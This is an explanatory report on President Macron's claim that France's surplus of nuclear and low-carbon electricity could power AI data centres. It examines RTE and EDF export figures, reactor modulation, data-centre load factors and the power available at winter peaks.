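# France's plan to power AI data centres with surplus nuclear electricity

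## What did Macron say about nuclear power and AI data centres?

France generates about two thirds of its electricity in nuclear reactors and exports its surplus to its neighbours. Since early 2025, President Emmanuel Macron has presented that surplus as a reason for technology companies to build artificial intelligence (AI) data centres in France. He repeated the argument on 10 March 2026 in a keynote speech to the second Nuclear Energy Summit in Boulogne-Billancourt, just outside Paris. He said that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of low-carbon electricity in 2025 and that, thanks to its nuclear plants, "we have the ability to open data centres, to build computing capacity". He spoke in French, and the English wording comes from Reuters' *France to harness nuclear power for AI data centre, says Macron* (2026), the record accompanying the pool footage of the speech.

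### Power, energy and the 90 TWh

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of supplying or using energy, as litres per minute is a rate of flow. A large reactor supplies roughly 1 to 1.6 GW. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy equal to one billion kilowatt-hours. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. RTE (2026), the operator of France's high-voltage grid, put French electricity consumption in 2025 at about 449 TWh, an average draw of about 51 GW.

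Macron's 90 TWh is a rounded figure for France's net electricity exports, which are the amount it sent abroad minus the amount it imported over the year. *BE 2025*, the annual review by the operator RTE, gives the 2025 balance as 92.3 TWh, a record and somewhat more than Belgium's total consumption. The balance covers the entire French system, including hydroelectric dams, wind farms and solar panels as well as reactors, and RTE credits the exports to French low-carbon generation as a whole. Because Macron went straight from the figure to "our nuclear plants", a listener could easily take the 90 TWh for a surplus from the reactors alone.

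Macron had already been imprecise about the nuclear share in February 2025, when he put it at more than 75% of French electricity. Rapin and Somon (2026), two senators who reviewed public support for nuclear research, give 66% of net production. His broader claim that the electricity is low-carbon is better supported, since RTE counts 95% of French production in 2025 as low-carbon. Hydro, wind and solar supply most of the electricity that the reactors do not.

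### What an AI data centre is, and why it draws steady power

An AI data centre is a large building, or a campus of them, that houses many thousands of specialised chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Developers use the chips to train models, which means adjusting the models' internal parameters using huge quantities of data, and then to run the finished models for users. A training run can keep its chips busy day and night for weeks. User requests rise and fall with the hour, but the chips are so expensive that an owner loses money whenever they are idle, and will usually look for other work to fill the quiet hours. Data centres' electricity demand therefore varies much less over the day and the year than that of households, whose heating helps push French consumption to its peak on winter evenings.

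A nuclear reactor costs a lot to build and comparatively little to run, so its owner wants steady demand at every hour. In May 2026, the Groupe de travail numérique (2026), a government-commissioned working group on digital technology, argued that data centres would benefit electricity producers by giving nuclear and renewable plants predictable, stable demand. The group also argued that France has too few data centres even for its own needs, since more than half of the electricity used for French digital activity is consumed abroad.

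In a study for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, Buffard and Rochegonde (2025) put data centres at 1 to 1.3% of world electricity consumption and AI at less than 0.2%. Those shares date from the spring of 2025, and the building boom has continued since. Buffard and Rochegonde also write that the world's data centres held steady at around 200 TWh a year until 2019 because efficiency gains kept pace with demand. France's net electricity exports in 2025 were a little under half that.

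### The summit, and what Macron asked of Europe

Belgium hosted the first Nuclear Energy Summit in Brussels in 2024. France organised the second with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, and invited more than 60 countries, according to the official press kit, France Diplomatie's *Deuxième Sommet sur l'énergie nucléaire* (2026). The aim was to turn an earlier pledge to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 into practical measures and, above all, finance. Belgium, Brazil, China and Italy joined the pledge on the day of the summit, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Four More Countries Join Global Commitment to Triple Nuclear Energy* (2026).

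The American and Israeli war with Iran made the summit urgent. It was entering its second week and had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Macron told the summit that countries too dependent on oil and gas expose themselves to pressure and even destabilisation, according to AFP's *EU chief, Macron say Mideast war exposes Europe energy vulnerability* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". Nuclear power's share of Europe's electricity had fallen from a third in 1990 to about 15%.

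Macron addressed most of his requests to the European Union, and few of them concerned computing. He wanted what he called the free movement of "decarbonised electrons", so that low-carbon electricity from different member states could flow into a common European mix. That request conflicts slightly with his remark about data centres, because unless French plants produce more, each terawatt-hour that data centres use in France leaves one less to export to countries such as Italy.

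Macron urged European countries to become competitive in small modular reactors (SMRs), a field where he saw the United States, Canada and China as ahead. An SMR supplies up to about 300 megawatts, roughly a third of a conventional reactor's output, and its makers hope to cut costs by building it in series in factories. Von der Leyen announced a €200 million guarantee for private investment in new nuclear technology and said she wanted SMRs running in Europe by the early 2030s. France also has catching up to do, since EDF, the state-owned company that runs its reactors, and its partners have gone back to redesign their SMR, Nuward, according to the press kit. China's vice prime minister told the same summit that his country expected to connect its Linglong One to the grid within the year, according to Energy Jobline's *Global Leaders Affirm Central Role for Nuclear at 2026 Nuclear Energy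 Summit* (2026).

Macron asked for standard designs across countries and manufacturers for reactors of all sizes, arguing that nobody can compete by building a new prototype each time. Bernama's *French President Says Nuclear Energy Key To 'Independence, Energy Sovereignty'* (2026), which carries a story from the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports that he also called for pooled financing, more interconnections between national grids and a "major project of common European interest". In a further clip from Reuters, he asked for European state aid rules that give nuclear projects full support. Crellin (2026), in *EU chief*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, pointed out that common designs could help France's EDF, which lost a Czech contract to a South Korean rival in 2024.

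Before Macron began his speech, in which he argued that nuclear power gives France energy independence, two Greenpeace activists climbed onto the stage and one asked him why France was still buying uranium from Russia. "We produce nuclear power ourselves," he answered. That is true of the electricity but much less true of the fuel. Crellin cites French customs data showing that 39% of the country's imported enriched uranium came from Russia in 2025. Macron conceded part of the point in his speech by calling for more diverse supplies of uranium and more investment in enrichment.

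### Did he promise any electricity to data centres?

Macron believes France has an advantage in powering AI, according to reports of his speech. He said that countries that build up AI on fossil fuels or new drilling would deepen "the climate dilemma", in the summary by ICJT (2026), a Slovenian nuclear training centre that republishes industry news. The reports by Reuters, AFP, Anadolu and the trade press mention no volume of electricity reserved for computing, no target in gigawatts and no new programme for data centres. In the editorial he signed for the press kit, Macron wrote more generally that AI needs large quantities of energy and that nuclear power can provide it without the carbon. The editorial gives no export figure.

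The headline on the Reuters footage says France is "to harness" nuclear power for AI, which reads like a decision. Reuters' summary of the speech also says the exports will let France meet the needs of AI, whereas Macron credited the nuclear plants and mentioned the exports alongside them. This small difference matters because exported electricity already has a buyer abroad.

Nor could a president hand out 90 TWh in a speech. Responsibility for French electricity lies with several bodies, and his own part is to set direction. He convenes the Nuclear Policy Council, which has met regularly since 2022 and lays down the main lines of national nuclear policy, as the Élysée (2025), the president's office, describes it. The council met two days after the summit at Penly in Normandy, where, according to World Nuclear News' *French ministerial council reiterates need for nuclear revival*, it reviewed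 progress on the six large reactors that France has decided to build. (Macron had told the summit that eight more were in preparation.)

The government turns policy into targets mainly through its multi-year energy plan. It issued the third edition, PPE3, by decree in February 2026. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale that March, Stéphane Travert, who chairs the economic affairs committee, said the purpose of such a plan is to define how the energy mix will change and to allow investment in low-carbon energy to resume.

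EDF operates France's 57 reactors and sells most of their output. RTE runs the high-voltage grid, connects large users to it and publishes the national statistics. A company that wants to build a big data centre therefore needs a grid connection from RTE and electricity from EDF or another seller. France's 90 TWh of net exports is the result of hourly trading between producers and buyers across Europe, not a stored reserve.

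### From "plug, baby, plug" to the SoftBank deal

Thirteen months before the nuclear summit, on 10 February 2025, Macron pitched the idea to investors as he closed the first day of the AI Action Summit, which France chaired jointly with India, at the Grand Palais in Paris. Switching into English, he told them that France had already identified 35 sites and had controllable low-carbon electricity. It also produced more electricity than it used, he said: "Last year, we exported 90 TeraWatt" (he meant terawatt-hours). The line people remember is "It's just 'plug, baby, plug'", which he contrasted with the "drill, baby, drill" of a good friend across the ocean, an allusion to Donald Trump. France, he said, had no need to drill. The official transcript is Macron (2025), *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*.

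Macron went further in 2025 than he would in March 2026. He said that the electricity was ready for use, and that France could host many data centres "on top of what we need" for its own companies and households. That holds only while those users leave enough electricity to spare. He also promised to speed up permits using the approach taken to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, with one person in charge and a fixed timetable, and he announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. At the same time, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*, EDF said that it would soon invite digital firms to express interest in suitable sites for data centres. The practical offer to the industry therefore dates from 2025, and the speech at Boulogne-Billancourt repeated the reasoning behind it to financiers and governments involved in nuclear power.

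Macron used the figure of 90 TWh in both speeches, although "last year" meant 2024 in the first and 2025 in the second. RTE's export balances for those years were 89.0 and 92.3 TWh, both of which round to 90 to the nearest ten.

By June 2026 Macron was crediting the surplus with attracting actual investments. On 1 June he and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, announced data centres in northern France. In Macron (2026), *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son*, he said they had put the deal together in two months thanks to available energy and the work of the nuclear industry, which had allowed France to export more than 90 TWh "for two years". RTE's figures show exports above 90 TWh in 2025 and just below that in 2024. He also credited RTE with preparing sites so that they could connect quickly.

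In that statement, unlike in the March speech, Macron gave a quantity for data centres. He said France had "guaranteed" three gigawatts for SoftBank's sites and wanted to go up to five. A guarantee in gigawatts concerns how much power a site can draw. He did not say which electricity would supply it, at what price, or how much of the exports it would absorb. He described the bargain as France turning energy it already had into AI capacity "for the whole world", while making up Europe's lag in computing. A few weeks earlier, the working group had instead argued from France's own unmet needs, which would imply a different number of data centres.

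Bloomberg's *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) reported in mid-June that Macron, with less than a year left in office, wanted people to remember him as the president who put Europe back in the technology race. His advisers had named the effort "Project Marengo", after a battle that Napoleon nearly lost before winning.

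## Where does France's exported electricity come from, and is it spare?

French power plants produced 547.5 TWh in 2025, of which 521.1 TWh was low-carbon. Reactors supplied 373.0 TWh, or 68.1% of the total, slightly more than the 66% that the two senators gave. Hydroelectric plants supplied 62.4 TWh, wind farms 49.6 TWh and solar panels 32.9 TWh. Gas, coal and oil plants together produced 18.7 TWh, the least since the early 1950s, according to RTE.

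RTE's *Bilan électrique 2025*, the summary volume of its annual review, gives exports of 103.6 TWh and imports of 11.3 TWh, which leaves net exports of 92.3 TWh, or 17% of production. Almost all of the imports passed through France to other countries. Users in France consumed 446.2 TWh, or 451 TWh once RTE corrects for the weather and the calendar. Before that correction, consumption and net exports together fall about 9 TWh short of production, and most of that gap is probably electricity that pumped-storage plants use to move water uphill.

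All these plants feed one grid, so nobody can trace an exported kilowatt-hour to a particular reactor or dam, but we can infer which plants would have produced less without exports. According to EDF's *Etude sur la modulation* (2026), markets call on plants in order of running cost, starting with wind and solar because they burn no fuel, then reactors, then gas plants and flexible hydropower. Without exports, some of the gas plants would have stopped, and most of the further cuts would have fallen on the reactors. Macron therefore had some reason to attribute the exports to the nuclear plants.

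### Weak demand and strong supply

France would not have had 92 TWh to sell if its own users had gone on consuming as they did before the pandemic. Consumption in 2025 was about 6% below the average for 2014 to 2019. EDF, which compares 2024 with 2017 to 2019, puts the missing demand at around 30 TWh a year. Had that demand returned while the plants produced the same amount, net exports would have been a little over 60 TWh, well short of a record. (The true figure would be somewhat higher, since reactors would have had less reason to turn down.)

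France produced 101 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2022, but only 11.5 TWh more than in 2019. The recovery of its reactors explains why it went from importing to exporting after 2022. Lower demand explains more of the increase in exports since 2019, when the reactors last ran this well. RTE also credits new interconnectors, the lines that join national grids, without which the extra electricity could not have been exported.

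Industry accounts for much of the weakness in electricity demand. Large sites connected directly to RTE's grid, most of them industrial, used 13% less in 2025 than before the crises, and the chemical industry accounted for most of the latest fall. Households and offices have kept some of the energy-saving habits they adopted when prices soared in 2022. The switch from oil and gas to electricity has also been slow. Fossil fuels still met 56% of France's final energy use in 2024, compared with 27% for electricity. Data centres have so far offset little of this weakness. Dedicated sites on RTE's grid used nearly 1 TWh in 2025, and those on the local distribution network used about 3 TWh in 2024.

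### Earlier surpluses, and the shortfall of 2022

France has had surplus electricity before. After the 1973 oil crisis it built many reactors, 48 of which entered service between 1978 and 1989, according to RTE's history of French electricity trading. The authorities also encouraged electric heating, but demand grew more slowly than planners had expected. From 1981 France exported more electricity than it imported, and net exports passed 60 TWh in 1993. They reached 76 TWh in 2002, a record that stood until 2024.

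The surplus then shrank. Consumption kept rising in the 2000s while production levelled off, and ageing reactors began to spend more time in maintenance. RTE regards such swings as normal in the industry, because power stations and lines take years or decades to build, whereas an economic crisis can change demand within months. On this view, the present surplus comes from a temporary mismatch between supply and demand, and may not last for the decades a data centre is planned to run.

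In 2022 France had no surplus and became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980. EDF had to inspect and repair reactors affected by stress corrosion, a form of cracking in metal under strain, while the pandemic was still disrupting its maintenance schedule. At the worst point, almost 65% of the nuclear fleet was shut down. Hydropower output was also low, and total electricity production fell to 446.3 TWh.

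The four reactors at Chooz and Civaux, which share a design, produced no electricity all year. This is a drawback of the standard designs that Macron recommended to Europe, because a fault found in one reactor can also be present in every other reactor of the same design.

The surplus is sensitive to reactor availability. RTE puts the fleet's 2025 availability at 74.0%, excluding the new Flamanville reactor, which was still being tested. The other reactors have a combined capacity of about 61 GW, so by a rough calculation each percentage point of availability adds a little over 5 TWh a year. If nothing else changed, a fall of about 17 points would eliminate 2025's net exports. In practice, other plants would make up part of the loss, but a bad year for reactors could still remove most of the surplus, while data centres connected in the meantime would keep drawing power.

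The 2025 record was also partly due to a lighter schedule of reactor inspections. Each reactor undergoes a major inspection every ten years, which usually keeps it shut for around six months. These inspections reduced the fleet's production by about 27 TWh in 2025, compared with an average of 43 TWh a year from 2016 to 2024. RTE expects the inspection programme to become heavier again after 2026.

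### Exports and nuclear output in 2026

The surplus grew again in the first half of 2026. Production rose by 4.6% to 284.3 TWh, according to RTE's *Review of the first half of 2026* (2026). Reactors contributed most of the increase, and wind and solar together added 6 TWh, by RTE's count. Weather-corrected consumption rose by only 1%, and RTE thought it too early to call that increase a real change of direction. RTE reported in July that net exports rose to 51.0 TWh, from 37.8 TWh in the first half of 2025.

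Doubling the half-year export figure would give 102 TWh for 2026, which is probably too high. French reactors produced 8.1 TWh more in the first six months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, but EDF's *Operational performance* page gives the same ten-month total for both years, 299.5 TWh. Nuclear output in October was 9.2% lower than a year earlier, and hydropower output was down 6.1% for the year to date.

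Many French reactors take cooling water from rivers and must cut output when the water is too warm or too low. In August, heat and drought made a record amount of nuclear capacity unavailable, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : le parc français bat son record de puissance indisponible* (2026). EDF replied that the effect on production was very small and that France was still exporting heavily. The record and EDF's reply can both be true, since a reactor may stop for only a few hot days in a season when demand is low.

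### Three meanings of "surplus"

RTE and EDF do not always mean the same thing by a surplus. RTE's *2025 Annual Electricity Review* describes the exports as France's "competitive and surplus production". When EDF writes of "production overcapacity", it means that plants could produce more if there were demand. A third quantity, between these two, is the electricity that plants were ready to produce in a given hour but held back.

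| Kind of surplus | Volume in 2025 | Would a new data centre use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Net exports | 92.3 TWh | Yes, in most hours: less electricity would go abroad |
| Output held back | About 33 TWh from reactors and 3 TWh from wind and solar | Yes, in hours when plants cut output for lack of buyers |
| Idle nuclear capacity | Roughly 30 TWh, mostly the same energy as the reactors' held-back output | Gradually, as EDF plans for higher demand |

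Exported electricity usually sells for well above what it cost to run the plant. RTE rejects the idea that France sells off its electricity cheaply, but it records that 13% of the exported volume sold for less than €10 per megawatt-hour, so those exports were worth very little at French prices.

Idle capacity is harder to measure. EDF says in *Estimated nuclear generation in France* that its teams are committed to keeping the fleet able to produce more than 400 TWh a year. The fleet produced 373.0 TWh in 2025, and adding the 33 TWh of output held back gives 406 TWh. The gap between 2025 output and 400 TWh is therefore largely the same energy as the 33 TWh, and adding the two would count most of it twice.

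France also has about 17 GW of gas, oil and coal plants that are idle most of the time. They could power data centres, but they don't count as surplus for a plan based on clean electricity because their output would not be low-carbon, and France keeps many of them for winter peaks.

### How a reactor turns down

The industry calls reducing a reactor's output "modulation". Most countries run their reactors at full power whenever they can. France relies too heavily on nuclear power to do this, so its engineers designed the reactors to adjust their output to demand.

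Operators reduce a reactor's power by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction, and by adjusting the amount of boron in the cooling water. A reactor can go from full power to 20% in about half an hour. Below that level its automatic controls no longer work fully, and the next step is to shut it down for at least 24 hours. In 2024 EDF shut down reactors 74 times to balance supply and demand. Most restarted on time, but three were about a day late and four about six hours late. EDF restarts reactors when demand is rising, so a late reactor is unavailable when its power is needed.

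A reactor cannot vary its power equally well throughout its fuel cycle. Near the end of the cycle, when the boron has almost run out, EDF avoids changing the reactor's power at all. Three to eight reactors are in this phase at any time, depending on the season.

EDF says it held back 33 TWh of nuclear output in 2025, while RTE puts the figure at about 30 TWh. Only part of this was spare. Of the 31 TWh held back in 2024, 18 TWh was to save fuel. Reactors refuel every 12 to 18 months, and EDF may delay refuelling so that a reactor can run through the winter. To make the fuel last, EDF reduces the reactor's output when electricity is cheap. An extra customer in those hours would have used fuel that the reactor needed later.

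The other 13 TWh was due to a lack of buyers. EDF does not break down the 2025 total this way, but the same proportions would give about 14 TWh, enough to run a 1.6 GW load all year if it were spread evenly over the hours, which it is not. The line between the two categories also moves over time. When EDF expects weak demand, it plans its fuel and maintenance accordingly, and some of the missing sales then appear in its accounts as fuel saving. With a reliable new customer, it could plan to produce more.

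### Why solar power makes reactors turn down more

In 2000, French reactors reduced their output mainly at night. By 2024, their output also dipped between 11 am and 5 pm, when solar panels produce the most, and this dip was deeper than the one at night.

Solar panels have almost no running costs, so the market takes their electricity before a reactor's. On a sunny spring afternoon, solar output is high, heating is off and many offices and factories need little power, especially at weekends, so there can be very little demand left for other plants to supply. Exports are of limited help because it is often sunny in neighbouring countries too. Germany and Belgium together had more than 115 GW of solar panels by the end of 2025.

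France added 5.9 GW of solar capacity in 2025, bringing its total to 30.4 GW. EDF expects modulation to rise from 33 TWh in 2025 to 42.5 TWh in 2028, even if demand grows moderately. It therefore expects its reactors to become more available, but doesn't expect to sell all the extra output. However, modulation exceeded 50 TWh in 1994, long before France had much solar power, because the nuclear fleet had grown faster than consumption. The same mismatch between supply and demand explains the present increase, which EDF attributes to both the growth of wind and solar and stagnant demand.

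The spot price is the wholesale price of electricity for delivery in a given period of the next day. When producers offer more electricity than buyers want, this price can fall below zero, and sellers then pay buyers to take electricity. This happened in 513 hours in 2025, up from 352 in 2024. A reactor that shuts down must stay off for at least a day, so its owner may prefer to keep it running and lose money for a few hours. Some wind and solar owners also had reason to keep producing, because their contracts paid them regardless of the market price.

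Other wind and solar farms stop generating when prices are negative, which cut their output by about 3 TWh in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. RTE ordered a further 0.1 TWh of cuts to keep the system in balance. These cuts are small compared with those at the reactors, but they are growing much faster.

### What modulation costs

EDF loses less from modulation than one might expect from the amount of electricity it does not generate. It turns reactors down when the price is below the cost of running them, so it would have lost money by selling that electricity. But selling less also means spreading the reactors' fixed costs over fewer terawatt-hours.

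Changing a reactor's power also adds costs through wear, more in the steam and water circuits that drive the turbine than in the reactor itself. Full stops and restarts are harder on the turbine than small adjustments. EDF's study lists possible extra spending of up to €15 million a year on chemicals for the reactor circuit, €30 million on more frequent turbine inspections and €15 to 20 million for one additional cleaning of a steam generator. Its largest annual figure, €280 million, is what EDF would pay if routine maintenance cost 10% more, but that increase is an assumption about the future.

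The evidence that modulation damages reactors is mixed. EDF reports that faster wear is established in a few cases and likely to appear in others, but it found no link between modulation and the stress corrosion of 2022. In 2025, several reactors that had modulated heavily developed unexpected deposits in their steam generators, and EDF could not determine whether modulation had caused them. EDF concludes that France should electrify faster, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it would sell much of the additional electricity. The conclusion could still be right, but the costs are EDF's own preliminary estimates.

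Staff must also prepare each change of power carefully, and some tests require a reactor to run steadily for days. This work is harder to schedule when output dips twice a day, at times that depend on the weather.

### What a new data centre would draw on

A data centre drawing 1 GW throughout 2025 would have used 8.76 TWh. France was a net exporter almost 99% of the time, so in most hours the first effect would have been to reduce exports by 1 GW. The data centre would have used only about 0.5 TWh of this total during the 513 hours with negative prices.

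Reactors also reduce output when prices are low but still positive, so the data centre would have drawn on held-back output for longer than that. As an illustration, if reactors had lacked buyers in a quarter of all hours, the site could have used up to 2.2 TWh that they would not otherwise have produced. Supplying the other three quarters of its electricity would still mainly have reduced exports.

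The benefit to the reactors could be a little larger than calculated here. Since 2020, the demand left for them to meet has fallen close to 20 GW several times, compared with a low of about 30 GW before 2015. A steady load raises that minimum. If it allows a reactor to stay at 20% power one afternoon instead of shutting down, the reactor is also available that night and the next morning, and EDF avoids a restart.

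This supports the working group's argument that data centres offer producers stable demand, but a constant load is not the best way to absorb a surplus that now peaks in the early afternoon. Such a load uses only a quarter of its electricity between 11 am and 5 pm. Water heaters that switch on at midday can use nearly all of theirs in those hours, which is why France has begun to move its cheap off-peak hours into the afternoon. A data centre could also shift consumption to the afternoon by postponing work that is not urgent, if its owner were willing to leave expensive chips idle for the rest of the day.

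## How many AI data centres could 90 TWh a year run?

A year has 8,760 hours, so 90 TWh a year is an average of 10.3 GW. If France could supply that much power steadily and data centres used all of it, that power would run seven or eight data centres the size of the largest AI data centre now operating. In practice, data centres use much less power than they contract for, and France's exports vary with the time of day and the weather.

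### From terawatt-hours to chips

A data centre uses some of its electricity for cooling and loses a little in transformers and backup supplies. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads add 20% to the electricity the computing equipment uses.

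Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks data centres by size, which the research group estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch assumes that when cooling is working hardest, the ratio of a data centre's total power to its computing power (PUE) is about 1.2 for large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. At those ratios, 90 TWh a year, or an average of 10.3 GW, would leave 8.6 or 7.3 GW for computing.

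Each chip also needs a share of its server's memory, processors and network links. In its November 2026 data centre updates, Epoch lists Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW and about 112,000 AI chips, or roughly 1.5 kW per chip with its share of the server. At that rate the French surplus would power about 5 to 6 million chips. (If the 170 MW includes cooling, the number would be somewhat higher.)

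Chips differ greatly in how much computing they do per kilowatt, so Epoch AI counts them in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI puts at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.2 million. Its computing equipment can draw 946 MW, or about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kW at Horinger.

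The French surplus would power about 9 to 10.5 million H100-equivalents if the equipment were as efficient as Colossus 2's. The world's largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. These are rough numbers. Epoch estimates that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

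The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of computing power. France's surplus would run seven or eight sites of that size, but only three or four like the 2,263 MW site Microsoft plans to complete in Wisconsin in 2028.

French data centres are much smaller. The most powerful one in mid-2025 had a capacity of 250 MW, according to EDF (2025). The centres that opened in 2024 had an average computing capacity of 20 MW, according to the telecoms regulator Arcep's survey, *Enquête annuelle « Pour un numérique soutenable »* (2025). Around 400 centres of that average size would use 90 TWh a year.

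### Why contracted power overstates use

A data centre's load factor is the energy it uses in a year divided by what it would use at full contracted power all year. A site that contracts for 100 MW and draws 40 MW on average has a load factor of 40%.

Load factors are low partly because developers ask for all the power a site might ever need before they build it. They then add computer rooms in stages and wait for customers to fill them. They also need a margin for the hottest days, when cooling uses the most electricity. RTE reports that consumption at new data centres rises slowly and remains far below the contracted power even after several years, and that some sites may never need all the capacity they first requested.

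French data centres had a load factor of about 38% in 2024, based on figures in *Prospective d'évolution des consommations des centres de données en France*, a 2026 study for ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. In it, de Montenay, Petit and colleagues counted 352 data centres with 2.46 GW of installed capacity and estimated that they used 8.16 TWh that year. A load factor of about 36% is also quoted. It is based on slightly different figures, 2.6 GW and 8.26 TWh a year, which Baldassin, Urvoy-Keller and Lopez Pacheco (2026) attribute to ADEME, citing the same study, in their conference presentation *Exploiting primary data to estimate datacenters consumption in France*.

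Both numbers are estimates, not meter readings. De Montenay and colleagues measured buildings using satellite images and land records and, where operators gave no figure, assumed that computer rooms took up half the floor space. They multiplied the area by typical consumption per square metre. They also used floor area to estimate a site's electrical capacity if its operator had not published it. Their 38% therefore depends heavily on assumptions about buildings, and it compares consumption with installed capacity, which can differ from the power a site has contracted from the grid.

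Their consumption figure is also probably too high. SDES's *La consommation d’électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026), from the environment ministry's statistics office, puts the total consumption of the 471 French data centres that each use more than 1 GWh a year at 4.3 TWh. That is about half the ADEME estimate, though it covers more sites. It is close to the roughly 3.8 TWh that dedicated data centres took from the RTE and Enedis grids in 2024 (Enedis runs most of the local distribution network). If the SDES total and the 2.46 GW figure are both right, the load factor is only 20%.

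Baldassin and colleagues also suspect that ADEME's method overestimates consumption. For a sample of sites with known floor areas, the method gave 2.29 TWh, while Enedis data showed 1.4 TWh. But they assumed 13 MWh per square metre, a figure they derived from a 2020 article, whereas the newer study by de Montenay and colleagues used 7.5 to 9.5 MWh, including cooling. The test is therefore weak evidence against the newer study, and the official statistics are better evidence.

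RTE's own customers have an even lower load factor. At the end of 2025, dedicated data centres on its grid had 770 MW of connection capacity, and RTE says they used 22% of their capacity on average. Their consumption of almost 1 TWh is only about 15% of what 770 MW could supply in a year. The two figures may differ because some of the capacity was added during the year or because RTE averaged the sites' individual rates. According to RTE's *Tableau de bord de suivi de l’électrification* (2026), RTE made 630 MW available to new data centres between 2022 and 2025, but those it connected from 2022 to 2024 never drew more than 35 MW during 2024.

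The older and smaller sites on the Enedis network use a larger share of their capacity. They used about 3 TWh in 2024 and had 0.9 GW of capacity in 2025, which gives a load factor of 38%. This is partly because network operators have been able to reduce oversized connections since the summer of 2025, which raises the load factor without any change in consumption.

AI data centres may fill up faster than these sites did, since one company often takes a whole building and wants its chips working immediately. Bruno Lafitte of ADEME cites the operator Data4's 250 MW campus, which he says uses 1.3 TWh a year, a load factor of 59%. The 1.3 TWh seems to be a forecast for the finished campus rather than a measurement, because all the dedicated data centres on RTE's grid used less than that in total in 2025.

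Estimates of electricity use based on connection rights depend heavily on the load factor. At the end of 2025, RTE had contracts for 14 GW of data centre connections, about half of it due to enter service by 2030. The table shows how much electricity data centres would use in a year with 14 GW of connections, and with 21 GW if the total grew by half.

| Load factor | Where it comes from | 14 GW of rights | 21 GW of rights |
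|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | RTE's average for data centres on its grid | 27 TWh | 40 TWh |
| 36% | The figures attributed to ADEME | 44 TWh | 66 TWh |
| 60% | Close to Lafitte's example | 74 TWh | 110 TWh |
| 90% | An AI site running almost flat out | 110 TWh | 166 TWh |

At a load factor of 36%, data centres with 21 GW of connection rights would use less than three quarters of France's 2025 net exports of 90 TWh. At 49% they would use all 90 TWh, and at 90% they would use almost twice that amount. These figures assume that developers build every project, which is unlikely.

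### Is the electricity there in every hour?

RTE reports that France was a net exporter almost 99% of the time in 2025, but this figure doesn't show how large the surplus was, because it counts an hour with 0.5 GW of net exports the same as an hour with 15 GW. During the roughly 100 hours of net imports, France was mainly importing because its neighbours had plenty of renewable electricity, according to RTE. Prices were negative in half of those hours, so the imports don't indicate a shortage either.

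The surplus varies a good deal. France's net exports reached a monthly record of 10.5 TWh in December 2025, an average of about 14 GW. Net exports fall around 7 pm on winter days, when French demand peaks, and in the sunny early afternoon in summer.

A constant load of 5 GW would have used 43.8 TWh in 2025 and left France with net exports of 48.5 TWh. France would still have exported in most hours. A constant load of 10 GW would have used 87.6 TWh and left net exports of only 4.7 TWh. At that load, France would have been a net importer in nearly half of all hours if hourly exports were spread evenly around their average.

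That is an upper estimate, because reactors that had cut output for lack of buyers could have supplied some of the new load. RTE's *Bilan du premier semestre 2026* (2026) reports 407 hours of negative prices in the first half of 2026. It also reports that reactors held back about 10 TWh when prices were low, down from 15 to 20 TWh in the first half of 2025, so less spare output was available to new users.

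Data centres are harder to supply on cold winter days, because prices are high and the available reactors are usually already running near full power. French demand in 2025 peaked at 88 GW, at 9 am on 14 January. The peak would have been 93 GW with 5 GW of data centres and 98 GW with 10 GW.

The first three months of 2025 were on average 1.2°C colder than the same months of 2024, and RTE estimates that this raised consumption by almost 6 TWh. That is about 2.3 GW for each degree, averaged over day and night. Running 10 GW of data centres would therefore add as much demand as a temperature drop of a little over 4°C, but all year round. If it had been 4°C colder at the January peak, demand would have reached about 97 GW without the data centres and 107 GW with 10 GW of them.

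France would first meet the extra demand by exporting less. If it was exporting 10 GW at the peak, its own plants could supply the data centres, and its neighbours would have to get that electricity elsewhere. If it was exporting less than that, it would need more hydropower, its gas and oil plants, or imports. Imports are possible because demand does not peak at the same time across Europe. Germany's evening peak, for example, comes about an hour before France's. However, a long cold spell can raise demand across much of the continent at once.

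The worst case is a cold winter in which many reactors are out of service, as they were in 2022. A drop of ten percentage points in reactor availability removes about 6 GW.

French rules allow electricity supply to fall short of demand for an expected three hours a year at most (RTE, *Fonctionnement du système électrique*, 2026). RTE checks whether the system meets this limit by simulating many combinations of weather and plant breakdowns. For the winter of 2025–26, RTE (2025) judged the risk of a shortage at peak times to be very low, so the system has room for some new load.

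From the winter of 2026–27, RTE uses central auctions to buy all the generating and other capacity needed for security of supply. A data centre that never reduces its load adds its full draw at peak demand to the capacity RTE must buy. If RTE can forecast the new load and enough plants exist, 10 GW of data centres would mainly raise the cost of supplying electricity in winter. Blackouts would become a serious risk if the data centres came online faster than the capacity needed to back them up.

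Since a constant load also helps the grid when demand is low, the best customer would use power steadily for most of the year and cut back on the coldest days.

### What flexible data centres could do

A data centre can reduce its draw on the grid by doing less computing for a while. Software can pause a training run at a convenient point, limit the power each chip uses, or send work to a site in another region. Requests from users are harder to delay, so the software has to distinguish them from jobs that can wait.

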